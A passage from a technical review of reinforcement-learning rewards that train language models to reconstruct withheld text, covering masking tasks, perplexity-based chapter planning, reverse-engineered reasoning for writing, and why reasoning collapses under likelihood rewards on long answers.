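At each step, the policy in *PretrainZero* reads 32 paragraphs, proposes 8 masks for each, and makes 8 attempts to fill in each mask. A mask earns 1 minus the share of correct attempts, or nothing if every attempt fails. For a mask that the policy fills in correctly with probability p, the expected reward is therefore

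(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The average reward is highest, at 0.65, when p is about 26%. The date with 20 plausible years would earn only 0.29 on average and the metaphor almost nothing, so the policy learns to avoid hopeless tasks without anyone labeling them. Lucky guesses can still mislead it, because a date that could be any of four years would earn nearly the maximum even though the policy could only guess.

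### How much the extra tasks helped

Golden Goose provides the best evidence that reconstruction can add to the existing supply. Lu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained for over 20,000 GPU-hours on 136,000 tasks. Only about 25% of those tasks still gave mixed rewards. They then trained it for another 1,100 GPU-hours, either on the old tasks alone or with the new ones added:

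| Further gain (points) | Old tasks only | With Golden Goose |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.63 | 2.71 |
| Coding | 0.95 | 2.12 |
| Science | 0.13 | 3.48 |

A stronger 4-billion-parameter model used up the old tasks much sooner, after about 300 steps. More training on them lowered its mathematics average from 71.7 to 70.4, while adding the new tasks raised it to 73.8, though that run was also longer (270 extra steps instead of 156). The number of useful tasks in a corpus therefore shrinks as the model improves.

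The evidence for broader transfer is weaker. On logic puzzles, the 4B model scored 81.28 with the new tasks and 81.06 with the old ones alone. Lu and colleagues cite better results on these puzzles, which the new data doesn't explicitly cover, but the old data includes logical reasoning. In cybersecurity, 100 steps of training raised the average on three benchmarks by 4.4 points, but more than three-quarters of that gain came from a multiple-choice test.

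Cen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 150,000 of their questions, which raised its average on seven benchmarks from 47.6 to 52.1. Continued pretraining on the source documents reached 48.3, and the best of three methods for cleaning those documents reached 48.7. All of these models also received the same 10,000 SFT examples, so learning to answer in a usable form probably doesn't explain the difference. However, a third of the gain came from MATH-500, where even random rewards have greatly improved some Qwen models, and the study had no random-reward control. Coding scores hardly changed.

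They also report that reinforcement learning matched continued pretraining on MMLU-Pro with about 10 million tokens instead of 1 billion. These figures count only tokens in the source documents and leave out the policy's rollouts and the use of GPT-4.1 and the grading model. The result suggests that developers can get more out of limited text, but not that doing so takes less compute.

For *PretrainZero*, the most useful comparison is with random masks on the same corpus:

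| Overall benchmark average | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.4 | 37.1 |
| Continued pretraining | 15.9 | 12.3 |
| SFT on masked text, without reasoning | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Random masks | 35.4 | 41.0 |
| Learned masks | 39.6 | 42.8 |

Learning what to hide accounted for more than half of the smaller model's gain and about a third of the larger one's. The two supervised controls made the models worse, as next-token training did in the RPT experiments, so they are easy to beat. The 4B model's lead over its untrained counterpart shrank from 7.3 points to 2.6 after both received the same verifiable-reward training. RLP's lead shrank similarly after post-training.

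### The tasks that filters remove

IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions, was the closest any of these projects came to testing open-ended work. The 4B Golden Goose model scored 76.1 on it before training on the new tasks and 76.4 after. Cen and colleagues describe MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench as tests of "open-ended reasoning", but the questions in both have fixed answers.

The filters also favor fixed answers. Cen and colleagues ask for a number, date, name or short phrase. The masking prompt in *PretrainZero* asks for entities and for answers that are short and as unique as possible. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) removes any problem that contains words such as "How" or "Explain", because the answers are hard to verify objectively. *LongRLVR* (2026) used books, scientific papers and code, in documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and kept at most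 one question per document, for a total of 46,000 questions.

Golden Goose can recover some of these discarded questions. One of its examples is a question about why a copper sulfate solution turns dark blue when ammonia is added. The policy reads most of the explanation and picks the missing chemical equation, which works because the other equations are wrong. This method would be much harder to apply to the silence after the phone call, because GPT-5 would have to write eight plausible but incorrect metaphors. If they were good, the policy could earn the reward only by recognizing which metaphor the author used. If they were bad, the policy might learn to avoid clichés, but it would still not have to think of a metaphor itself.

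## Rewarding a plan that makes the real chapter more likely

A chapter of a novel has no short, unique answer, so filters like these would discard it. Gurung and Lapata train on chapters by rewarding a plan for helping a frozen copy of the model predict the real chapter. They call this reward VR-CLI (verifiable rewards via completion likelihood improvement). They also had people read the resulting chapters, so the experiment is some of the most direct evidence on whether reconstruction rewards improve creative writing.

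### From perplexity to reward

Let x be the notes on the story so far, y the real next chapter and a the plan. The improvement is

I = (1 − PPL(y | x, a) / PPL(y | x)) × 100

where PPL is the frozen copy's per-token perplexity.

Suppose the real chapter has a perplexity of 20.0 without a plan and 19.6 with one. Then I = (1 − 19.6/20.0) × 100 = 2, which is just enough for the full reward. Other plans for the same chapter would earn less:

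| Perplexity with the plan | Improvement I (%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20.2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 19.995 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 19.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 19.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 19.6 | 2.0 | 1 |

The thresholds are at 0.05, 1 and 2. A 2% improvement has a large effect over a whole chapter because it applies to every token. It raises the average log-probability per token by log(20/19.6) = 0.0202. Over 2,500 tokens, about the length of an average chapter in the dataset, that adds up to 50.5, so the plan makes the chapter about 10²² times more likely.

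The lowest threshold is very lenient. An improvement of 0.05% earns half the maximum reward, though it makes a 2,500-token chapter only about 3.5 times more likely. Gurung and Lapata set it this low to encourage promising plans early in training, when large improvements were rare. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict on average (I = −0.06). Improvements beyond 2% earn nothing extra. GRPO compares 16 plans for each chapter, so if all 16 pass 2%, they all get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the chapter.

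### What the policy already knows

The dataset contains 30 novels from 2024 or later, which reduces the risk that the models had memorized them. Gurung and Lapata used 22 books (1,004 chapters) for training, 4 (162 chapters) for validation and 4 (181 chapters) for testing. Because they split the data by book, the policy couldn't do well on the test by learning a particular author's plot or style. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

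The policy gets a lot of help. Its input averages about 6,400 tokens and includes a synopsis of the chapter it has to plan, about 7% as long as the chapter. One synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing." The sketch of the whole novel also reveals later events, because a language model wrote it from summaries of every chapter, including those after the one to be planned.

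The author has therefore already decided what happens next, and the policy only has to work out how to develop it. That is part of a novelist's work, but it is much narrower than inventing a plot. The experiment can't show whether the policy would choose better events on its own.

### What readers preferred

Gurung and Lapata compared four ways of writing a chapter. In the first, the base model wrote directly from the notes. In the second, called "untrained reasoning", the same model first wrote a plan, without special training. In the third, the trained policy wrote the plan and the frozen base model wrote the chapter. In the fourth, a model fine-tuned on the real chapters wrote without a plan. The same frozen model wrote the prose in the first three, so any difference in quality among them comes from the plan.

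The readers worked in creative writing and were recruited through the research platform Prolific. For each comparison, one reader who had not read the novel was given the story notes and two possible chapters. A comparison took about half an hour. Each pair of methods had 20 comparisons, five from each test book.

Gurung and Lapata converted the judgments into preference probabilities with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each method a strength and predicts how often it beats another. With two methods and no ties, that probability is simply wins divided by wins plus losses. They also published win rates that count ties, and the two sets of percentages together reveal the underlying counts for the trained 7B planner:

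| Criterion | Preferred over base (%) | Wins–losses–ties | Preferred over untrained reasoning (%) | Wins–losses–ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 76.5 | 13–4–3 | 64.7 | 11–6–3 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 13–3–4 | 70.6 | 12–5–3 |
| Language | 80.0 | 12–3–5 | 58.8 | 10–7–3 |
| Development | 52.9 | 9–8–3 | 66.7 | 10–5–5 |
| Plot | 52.9 | 9–8–3 | 62.5 | 10–6–4 |
| Character | 46.7 | 7–8–5 | 61.5 | 8–5–7 |

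Compared with the base model, the trained planner made chapters more creative and better written, but had almost no effect on plot or character. The effect on plot may have been small because both versions had to follow the same events from the synopsis.

The trained planner's 13 to 4 win over the base model is encouraging but fragile. If readers had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 5% of the time. A split at least as uneven as the trained planner's 11 to 6 win over the untrained planner would happen about a third of the time. This second comparison matters more for judging the reward, because asking the untrained model to plan first already beat the base model by 12 to 6. The evidence that planning helps is therefore about as strong as the evidence that training the planner helps, and neither is conclusive with 20 comparisons.

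The results by genre also raise doubts about how well the reward tracks quality. Gurung and Lapata write in their abstract that the effect is more pronounced in science fiction and fantasy. This is true of perplexity, where the trained plans' average improvement was 1.68% in science fiction, 1.11% in fantasy, 0.91% in romance and 0.60% in historical fiction. But when readers compared chapters with the base model's, the trained planner had four wins, four losses and two ties in fantasy, and nine wins, no losses and one tie outside it. Historical fiction had the smallest improvement in perplexity, yet readers preferred the trained planner there by 6 to 2. With only four test books, these differences could easily be chance, but they don't support the claim about fantasy.

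Gurung and Lapata tested the link more directly by comparing each plan's improvement with the reader's judgment. Across 60 judgments of the 7B models, the rank correlation was 0.33 (p = 0.01). The reward is somewhat related to what readers like, but it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the rankings. The judgments are not fully independent, since they cover the same 20 chapters three times.

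Because the readers' judgments were noisy, the true correlation is probably higher than 0.33, though it is hard to say by how much. When three readers judged the same 20 pairs, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.21 for overall quality and only 0.06 for language. Even a perfect reward would correlate poorly with the judgments of readers who disagree this much.

In early tests, readers almost always preferred the real chapters to generated ones. This isn't surprising when a 7-billion-parameter model is compared with published novelists, but it means the experiment doesn't show a policy surpassing the text it learned to predict.

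### The weaker model and the fine-tuned one

The 3B planner beat its base model by only 9 to 8. It beat untrained reasoning by 10 to 6 overall but lost to it on creativity and language. These results are probably weak because the smaller model barely learned to earn the reward. Even after training, its plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict in three of the four genres. The results therefore don't show that readers dislike what the reward encourages. Gurung and Lapata suggest that larger models are better at learning this kind of reasoning, though two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

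The 7B model fine-tuned on the chapters lost to the base model 17 to 3 and to the trained planner 18 to 2. It often repeated itself, even though the researchers cut the most obvious repetitions before readers saw the text. They blame overfitting and expect fine-tuning would work better with far more data.

This control rules out exposure to the novels alone as the cause of the improvement, but it was easy to beat, like the damaged control in the RPT experiments. The result is still useful for someone with only a thousand chapters, because a reward that uses the chapters only to score plans can improve on the base model even when direct imitation of the same chapters fails.

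### What the trained plans contain

The trained planner doesn't seem to succeed by reproducing the real chapters' wording. Word overlap with those chapters (ROUGE-L F1) was 0.10 for the base model and 0.11 for both the untrained and trained planners. The trained planner's chapters were also about as long and as varied in vocabulary as the base model's, so readers were not simply choosing longer or more varied text.

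The planner's own writing changed much more, as it learned to restate its story notes. The share of three-word sequences in its reasoning that did not occur in the notes fell from 60.7% before training to 29.8% after.

The frozen model can read those notes too, so restating them adds no new information. Restating them can still help by putting the relevant details right before the chapter. Knowing which established facts matter for a scene is a useful skill that might carry over to other long documents. But it is mostly a skill of selection, so the gain in creativity is somewhat puzzling.

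One published example suggests that some of the reward went to plans a human editor would reject. In a chapter from *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*, residents of a home for unwed mothers cast a spell that transfers one girl's constant vomiting to their doctor. The untrained 7B model wrote a sensible plan that followed the spell step by step and described the girls' growing bond. The plan improved perplexity by 1.50% and received a reward of 0.9.

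The trained model's plan mentions the spell, then jumps ahead to a character reuniting with her daughter, which has nothing to do with this chapter. It states four times that the chapter ends with a "sense of closure". Yet it improved perplexity by 2.58% and would earn the full reward. It isn't clear why this plan helped the frozen model more, but perplexity evidently can't replace judging whether a plan makes sense.

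### Subtracting the value of generic advice

The repetition was common enough that Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025), in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, changed the reward. They found that the original one encouraged generic writing advice, such as that the chapter should be interesting. Such advice can make almost any chapter a little easier to predict. The new, contrastive reward therefore subtracts half of the improvement on a random chapter from another book:

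R = I(real chapter) − 0.5 × I(random chapter)

Suppose a generic plan improves prediction of the real chapter by 2.0% and of the random one by 1.8%, while a specific plan improves them by 1.6% and 0.2%. The original thresholds would give the generic plan 1 and the specific plan 0.9. The contrastive reward gives them 1.1 and 1.5, so the specific plan scores higher. Every plan in a GRPO group is compared against the same random chapter, so no plan scores higher because it was given an easier one.

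The final plans became much less repetitive, with the ratio of distinct words to total words rising from 0.046 to 0.136. In an example from *The God of the Woods*, the old plan twice calls the chapter important and predicts that readers will be eager to know what happens next. In the new plan, a young woman in a holding cell uses sarcasm to deflect an accusation while she worries about her brother. A writer could use the new plan, though it still follows the synopsis closely.

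Gurung and colleagues don't report having readers compare chapters written under the two rewards. The contrastive reward clearly fixes a problem with the plans, but we don't yet know whether it also improves the chapters.

The main aim of LiteReason is to reduce the compute needed for reasoning. It uses latent reasoning, in which a model feeds vectors back into itself instead of writing out every thought in words. A small added network produces these vectors. When the policy writes a special tag with a number from 1 to 5, the network takes that many hidden steps, and then the policy resumes writing text.

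To train the network, the researchers sampled the model's reasoning, kept the attempts with a positive reward and replaced some sentences in them with tags. The network learned to produce vectors that helped the model continue after the missing sentences. They then trained the policy with GRPO and updated the network after every pass through the data.

| Qwen 2.5 7B on next-chapter planning | Contrastive improvement | Tokens per response |
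|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.067 | 832 |
| Trained with ordinary reasoning | 0.666 | 721 |
| Trained with LiteReason | 0.478 | 193 |

LiteReason achieved 69% of the gain from ordinary training with 73% fewer tokens per response, so much of the written reasoning was apparently unnecessary. It also cut the number of text tokens the policy generated during training from 108.8 million to 54.9 million.

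Gurung and colleagues repeated the human evaluation, again with 20 comparisons for each pair of methods. Readers ranked the ordinary trained planner first, LiteReason second, and the untrained model and two other latent-reasoning methods well below. This partly replicates the original result with a better reward, but with the same novels and model family.

The follow-up also measured whether training on chapters affected other abilities. The planner trained with ordinary reasoning scored 27.3% on GSM-Hard, a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, the same as the untrained model. Its score went from 78.7% to 78.8% on MMLU-Redux, a corrected general-knowledge exam, and from 11.3% to 10.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Learning to plan chapters did no serious harm to these scores, but it didn't produce the exam gains that token and sentence prediction did.

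Neither paper tests the planner on another kind of writing, such as an essay or a story without a synopsis. Gurung and colleagues also trained separate models to spot plot holes in short stories, but they don't report trying the chapter planner on that task. A planner that had learned to keep track of what each character knows might have done better on it without further training.

### Searching for the reasoning behind a finished text

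*R2-Write* (2026) compares several existing reasoning models with versions that answer without thinking first, and reports that thinking helps much less on two writing benchmarks than on mathematical ones. This may be because the models have rarely seen useful reasoning about writing. Good stories are easy to find, but few writers record the thoughts that led to them.

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, try to reconstruct those thoughts. They use the same basic signal as Gurung and Lapata, the perplexity of a good text given some reasoning, but to build training data rather than to reward a policy. They presented the work at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

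For a request x and a good response y, they look for the reasoning z* that makes y easiest to predict:

z* = the z that minimizes PPL(y | x, z)

There are far too many possible z to check, so they improve a first draft step by step:

1. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model writes initial reasoning for the request.
2. The model takes one segment of that reasoning and proposes more detailed alternatives.
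3. A program inserts each alternative and measures the perplexity of the good response.
4. The program keeps the version with the lowest perplexity, which may be the original segment.
5. The process moves to another segment until perplexity is low enough or the search reaches its limit.

The model that proposes the alternatives can see the good response. Its instructions discourage copying, but it can still use hindsight, whereas Gurung and Lapata's policy has to plan without seeing the chapter. If a story ends with an unexpected betrayal, the search can add a thought about betrayal even though nothing in the request suggested one. The result is a plausible explanation of the text, but its author may not have worked that way.

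Wang and colleagues built 20,000 examples this way. The responses came from Reddit writing forums, classic literature and existing datasets of model conversations and long-form writing. They mixed in existing reasoning data on subjects such as mathematics and code, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base to produce both the reasoning and the response. The resulting model, DeepWriter-8B, was not itself trained with a reconstruction reward. They describe the method as an alternative to learning from stronger models, but some of the source datasets contain text written by language models, so DeepWriter-8B still learned partly from other models' output.

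They evaluated it on LongBench-Write, which tests very long outputs, on HelloBench, which uses requests from real users, and on WritingBench. The WritingBench column averages scores across its six domains.

| Model | LongBench-Write | HelloBench, open questions | HelloBench, creative text | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.1 | 83.7 | 87.6 | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.7 | 97.8 | 83.9 | 93.2 | 78.7 |
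| LongWriter-8B | 76.5 | 80.1 | 82.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepWriter-8B | 91.3 | 82.6 | 87.5 | 71.8 |
| DeepWriter without the search | 83.2 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 68.0 |
| DeepWriter without the 20,000 examples | 82.9 | 70.9 | 73.7 | 62.7 |

DeepWriter came close to GPT-4o on most measures and beat it on very long outputs. These scores are impressive for such a small model, but they all come from model judges. Claude 3.7 graded LongBench-Write and WritingBench and gave its own outputs the highest scores on both. DeepWriter's large lead over LongWriter-8B is less informative than it looks, because LongWriter starts from an older Llama model.

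The last two rows are more useful because they start from the same Qwen model. On WritingBench, the new examples added 9.2 points. Examples with only the unrefined reasoning provided 5.4 of those points, and the perplexity search added the other 3.8. On very long outputs, nearly all of the improvement came from the search.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selecting for low perplexity, because the search also made the reasoning longer and more detailed, and the model that refined it had seen the response. A control with random selection among the same alternatives would show whether selecting for low perplexity helped or whether any added detail would have helped.

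The study also lacks a control model fine-tuned on the same requests and responses without the reasoning. Removing the 20,000 examples removes both the good writing and the reasoning behind it, so that comparison can't separate their effects. Plain SFT on good writing greatly raised another Qwen model's WritingBench score, so part of DeepWriter's gain may come from training on the texts themselves. Wang and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B struggled to learn the reasoning in preliminary tests, so the method may depend on the starting model.

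One of their ablations provides some evidence of transfer between kinds of writing. Removing the examples about literature, the arts and ordinary life lowered the model's score on WritingBench's literature and arts requests only from 70.6 to 69.8. The model scored 57.7 without any of the 20,000 examples, so the remaining ones, which include academic and functional writing, were enough for about 94% of the gain on these requests.

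We would expect that if the model had learned a general way of planning and writing, but it could also have learned to produce the long, well-organized answers that a model judge rates highly in any genre. The literary score also looks rather unstable. In another ablation, Wang and colleagues stopped encouraging phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait" in the reasoning, and the score fell to 62.0, a drop more than ten times as large as the one from removing the literary examples.

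## Why models stop reasoning when the withheld answer is long

The chapter planner in the follow-up study kept writing long plans after training, but other models trained to make a long text more predictable have learned to write almost no reasoning. The clearest case comes from Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Meta, who trained 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models on four datasets. They compared likelihood rewards with SFT and, where possible, with an answer checker.

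Two of the datasets have short mathematical answers: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The other two mostly have long reference answers: about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and about 50,000 responses to general instructions from a collection called Alpaca. The likelihood rewards included the log-probability of the reference answer and versions of three earlier rewards: VeriFree's plain probability, RLPR's mean token probability, and JEPO's group-level version of the log-probability. (The experiments leave out a related method, NOVER, which uses a geometric mean of per-token perplexities.)

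### Results on short answers

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model always chooses its most likely next token.

| Model and dataset | Untrained | SFT | Answer checker | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 14.4 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 18.3 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 9.9 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 |
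| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 11.5 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 |

Training with likelihood rewards worked as well as training with the answer checker, or slightly better, and it needed no program to check answers. But the result depends on how words are sampled from the model. With random sampling at the standard temperature of 1, the Llama model trained on log-probability solved 34.7% of MATH problems, and the one trained with the checker solved 41.4%. Training on log-probability leaves some probability on every plausible answer, so random sampling sometimes picks a wrong one.

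SFT on the answers can't explain these gains, because it trained the models to answer without reasoning and they did worse than before training. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) provides further evidence by comparing a likelihood reward with a right-or-wrong reward on short answers, using an update that never trains the model directly on the reference. The two rewards tied at 31.5% on mathematics and science, and the likelihood reward did better on general-knowledge exams, 36.4% to 34.6%.

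### Results on long answers

| Model and dataset | Perplexity, untrained | Perplexity, SFT | Perplexity, log-probability | Reasoning tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

On long answers, the log-probability reward matched SFT to two decimal places in all four experiments. The token counts include five tokens of formatting, which are there even when the model writes no reasoning. Llama therefore wrote about four tokens of reasoning before each proof, and Qwen wrote none.

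The little reasoning that remained made no difference to how well Llama predicted the proofs. Kwiatkowski and colleagues estimated the log-likelihood of the real proofs twice, using one chain of thought per proof and then averaging over 32. Both estimates were −1.1124 per token. On MATH, where Llama still reasoned, they were −0.79 and −0.68. Reasoning did help Llama predict MATH's short answers, since its perplexity was 2.21 with the log-probability reward and 2.63 with SFT.

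RLPR's mean token probability led to the same collapse and slightly worse perplexity. VeriFree's reward, which approaches zero on long answers, barely changed the length of the reasoning before proofs.

### How SFT can do all the work

The mathematics of the log-probability reward explains how a model can improve without reasoning. Let x be the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the withheld answer. Training tries to maximize the average reward

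J = Σ π(z | x) × log π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible chains of thought and π is the model's probability. Both factors depend on the model's weights, so the product rule splits the gradient in two:

∇J = average over z of [ log π(y | x, z) × ∇log π(z | x) + ∇log π(y | x, z) ]

The reasoning term, before the plus sign, makes a chain of thought more likely in proportion to how well it predicts the answer. The SFT term, after the plus sign, directly raises the probability of the reference answer, whatever the reasoning contains.

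Suppose a model writes four chains of thought before a proof, and it predicts the real proof slightly less well after the longer ones. RLOO, an algorithm related to GRPO, compares each chain's reward with the average of the other three.

| Length of reasoning | Log-probability of the real proof | Difference from the other three |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tokens | −340 | −8.7 |
| 250 tokens | −336 | −3.3 |
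| 100 tokens | −332 | +2.0 |
| 10 tokens | −326 | +10.0 |

The reasoning term makes the shortest chain more likely. After enough updates, all four chains are about 10 tokens long and score about −326. Their scores then barely differ, so the reasoning term has almost nothing left to reinforce. The SFT term doesn't depend on differences between rollouts, so it keeps improving the prediction of the proof, and training ends with an SFT model that writes a few stray tokens before its answers.

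VeriFree's gradient has the same two parts, but its SFT term is multiplied by the probability of the whole answer. That probability is practically zero for a long proof, so the model doesn't learn the proof, but it doesn't stop reasoning either.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced JEPO in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* and varied the weight of its SFT term. On MATH, lower weights worked better. They suspect that a high weight lets the model memorize the answer even when the reasoning before it is poor. On proofs, higher weights worked better. When they trained a 70-billion-parameter model without the SFT term, the likelihood it assigned to test proofs leveled off at a lower value. They suggest that the reasoning before a proof is usually only an outline, so the model still has to learn how to write the proof.

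### Possible causes and attempted fixes

Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't claim to fully explain the collapse, and their best-supported finding is about how it begins. They sampled 1,000 chains of thought from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems in each of two datasets, then measured the correlation between length and reward. On the proofs, longer reasoning went with a slightly higher likelihood reward when they pooled all the problems, but a lower one within a single problem. RLOO and GRPO compare only rollouts on the same problem, so both would push the model toward shorter reasoning.

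This can't be the full explanation, because MATH has the same negative correlation. The reasoning never recovered on long answers, but on MATH it shortened early in training and then recovered, presumably because the model learned to reason in ways that helped.

The researchers tried three ways to keep the models reasoning. One was a penalty for every token below a minimum length, set to roughly cancel what the model gained by shortening its reasoning. In the invented example, going from 400 tokens to 10 gains 14 points, so the penalty per missing token would be 14/390, or about 0.036. Another was a stronger KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. These two methods preserved the reasoning, but the models then predicted the real answers less well.

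The third fix was a warm start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had noticed that the untrained model predicted a proof better right after the question than after its own reasoning, perhaps because it wasn't used to having reasoning between the two. They generated reasoning from the untrained model and ran SFT only on the real answers that followed it. When they then applied the likelihood rewards, the reasoning shrank to between 100 and 200 tokens instead of about 5, so unfamiliarity seems to cause part of the collapse. But perplexity still only matched SFT, so the reasoning that remained wasn't useful.

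The remaining explanations are mostly untested. Long chains of thought may take longer to train because it is harder to work out which of several hundred tokens helped. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that, if so, the length penalty should have helped, and that this explanation doesn't account for why the early dip on MATH occurs with log-probability but not with plain probability.

They also suggest that a model can do hidden reasoning in its internal layers while it processes a long answer, but that a short answer has too few tokens for this. They propose testing the idea with datasets whose answers range gradually from short to long.

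A simpler possibility is that a proof already contains its own reasoning. When the reward measures the likelihood of the tenth line, the model can see the first nine lines of the real proof. A chain of thought that finds the right approach helps with the opening, but after that the proof itself reveals the approach. A numerical answer such as 33 gives no such help, so the model has to work out the solution in its chain of thought. One could test this by measuring separately how much the reasoning helps with the first and last parts of each proof, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues don't report such a test.

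### JEPO's better result with more training

Tang and colleagues got a more encouraging result on proofs with JEPO, which credits each chain of thought with how much it raises the logarithm of the group's average probability. Suppose one chain gives the real answer a probability of 0.2 and another gives it 0.002. The log of their average is −2.29. Removing the better chain would lower it to −6.21, so that chain gets +3.92. Removing the worse one would raise it to −1.61, so that chain gets −0.68. The simple log-probability reward would give them +4.61 and −4.61. JEPO penalizes a failed attempt much less when another attempt succeeds, which might make it less risky to keep reasoning.

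Tang and colleagues found that Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters predicted unseen proofs better when trained with JEPO than with SFT for the same number of passes through the data, and JEPO was still ahead at the end of training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no such advantage with JEPO on their smaller models, where Llama's reasoning before proofs shrank to 34 tokens. They note that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues' models were also larger, so we can't yet say which difference mattered.

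The result also doesn't establish that better reasoning caused the improvement. JEPO samples four chains of thought per proof, so each pass takes far more compute than a pass of SFT. It also trains the model to predict the same proof after different chains of thought, and Tang and colleagues observe that this adds diversity. The diversity alone might reduce overfitting. A useful control would put reasoning about a different theorem before each proof. If the advantage remained, the content of the reasoning would not be responsible for it.

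Tang and colleagues also tested an intermediate case, about 22,000 problems whose answers are mathematical expressions. A program couldn't reliably check at least 40% of them. On those problems, a model judge rated JEPO slightly better than training with the program alone. But training with the program alone also improved performance on them, so some of the skill carried over from problems with checkable answers. Likelihood rewards may be most useful for answers like these, which are short but hard to compare.

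### Weighting the words that depend on the reasoning

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, argue that the problem comes from adding up log-probabilities over the whole answer. Their main task, ParaRev, asks a model to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers' comments. In one example, the model sometimes worked out correctly that a section had moved and sometimes gave up. The total log-probability of the real revision was higher when the model gave up. Most tokens in the revision were about equally likely either way, and only three varied much in probability across 16 chains of thought.

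A short calculation shows why this gets worse with length. Suppose one token in an answer of t tokens depends on the reasoning, and good reasoning raises its log-probability by δ. The other tokens vary randomly with standard deviation σ. The strength of the signal relative to the noise is then about

δ / (σ × √t)

If δ is five times σ, the ratio is 1 for a 25-token answer and 0.25 for a 400-token answer. The estimate assumes that the random variations are independent. If they are correlated, the ratio falls even faster as the answer gets longer.

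Direct Reasoning Optimization therefore gives more weight to the reference tokens whose log-probability varies most across the sampled chains of thought. In the sentence "She burned the letter before reading it", most of the weight would probably go to "burned" and "before", and little to "the". The method also subtracts each token's log-probability when the reasoning is masked, because earlier words in the reference can make later ones easy to guess. (After "Lionel", "Messi" is likely even if the reasoning was bad.) But this subtraction cancels out under GRPO if the masked version is the same for every rollout, so any benefit probably comes from the weighting.

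Xu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 4,600 paragraphs and compared its revisions with GPT-4o's. A 50% win rate would mean the two sets of revisions were equally good.

| Model | Win rate, GPT-4o as judge (%) | Win rate, Claude as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.8 | 48.6 |
| Word-overlap reward | 31.1 | 42.8 |
| Total log-probability, strict length control | 31.1 | 44.0 |
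| Total log-probability, relaxed length control | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Weighted tokens | 51.8 | 58.8 |
| Real revision | 94.6 | 100.0 |

When Xu and colleagues trained a model with weighted tokens, its output grew from about 1,000 to over 2,500 tokens. With the total log-probability, it collapsed to below 100. Their training updates only the sampled tokens and has no SFT term, so an SFT term did not cause this collapse, although it can explain how a model improves without reasoning.

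The quality results are less decisive. The test set has about 240 paragraphs, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 6 points. The weighted reward beat the better total-log-probability version by 3.9 points under one judge and 7.8 under the other. Xu and colleagues describe the improvement over the untrained model as up to 4.25 times as large, which is true with Claude as judge, but with GPT-4o it was about twice as large. The better total-log-probability version also beat the untrained model even though its reasoning had collapsed, so perhaps revising a paragraph doesn't require much written reasoning.

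The judges could also read the real revision, so its near-perfect score is unsurprising. The test mostly measures whether a model makes the same changes as that revision. A different change that improved the paragraph just as much might lose.

In a revised version of the paper, Xu and colleagues report another kind of collapse, in which the model in one run learned to return the paragraph unchanged. They now use a rubric judge to discard groups in which every attempt fails basic requirements drawn from the real revision, so the method no longer relies only on likelihood.

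The revised version also includes a modest test of transfer. Training on medical questions with reference answers raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on HealthBench, a separately built set of medical questions, from 42.8 to 44.9, and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 48.7 to 49.3. The HealthBench questions are the same kind of task as the training questions. The comparison is with the models before this training, so the gain could come from practice with medical answers instead of better reasoning.

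### A similar collapse in the writing itself

Rewarding likelihood can also make the finished text predictable. Unlike reconstruction rewards, which use the likelihood of a withheld text, the rewards that Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* use the likelihood a model assigns to its own words. The model earns the highest reward by always choosing the most likely next word, so training pushes it toward stock phrases.

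Their correction resembles Xu and colleagues' weighting. They fine-tune a model on good writing and give extra credit to words that became more likely as a result, unless the model was already nearly certain of them:

reward = log s + k × (1 − s)^λ × log(s / b)

Here b and s are the word's probability before and after fine-tuning, and k and λ control the size of the correction. With k and λ both set to 1, a word that went from 90% to 95% scores −0.05, about the same as without the correction. A word that went from 5% to 30% scores +0.05 instead of −1.20, so the more distinctive word now scores slightly higher.

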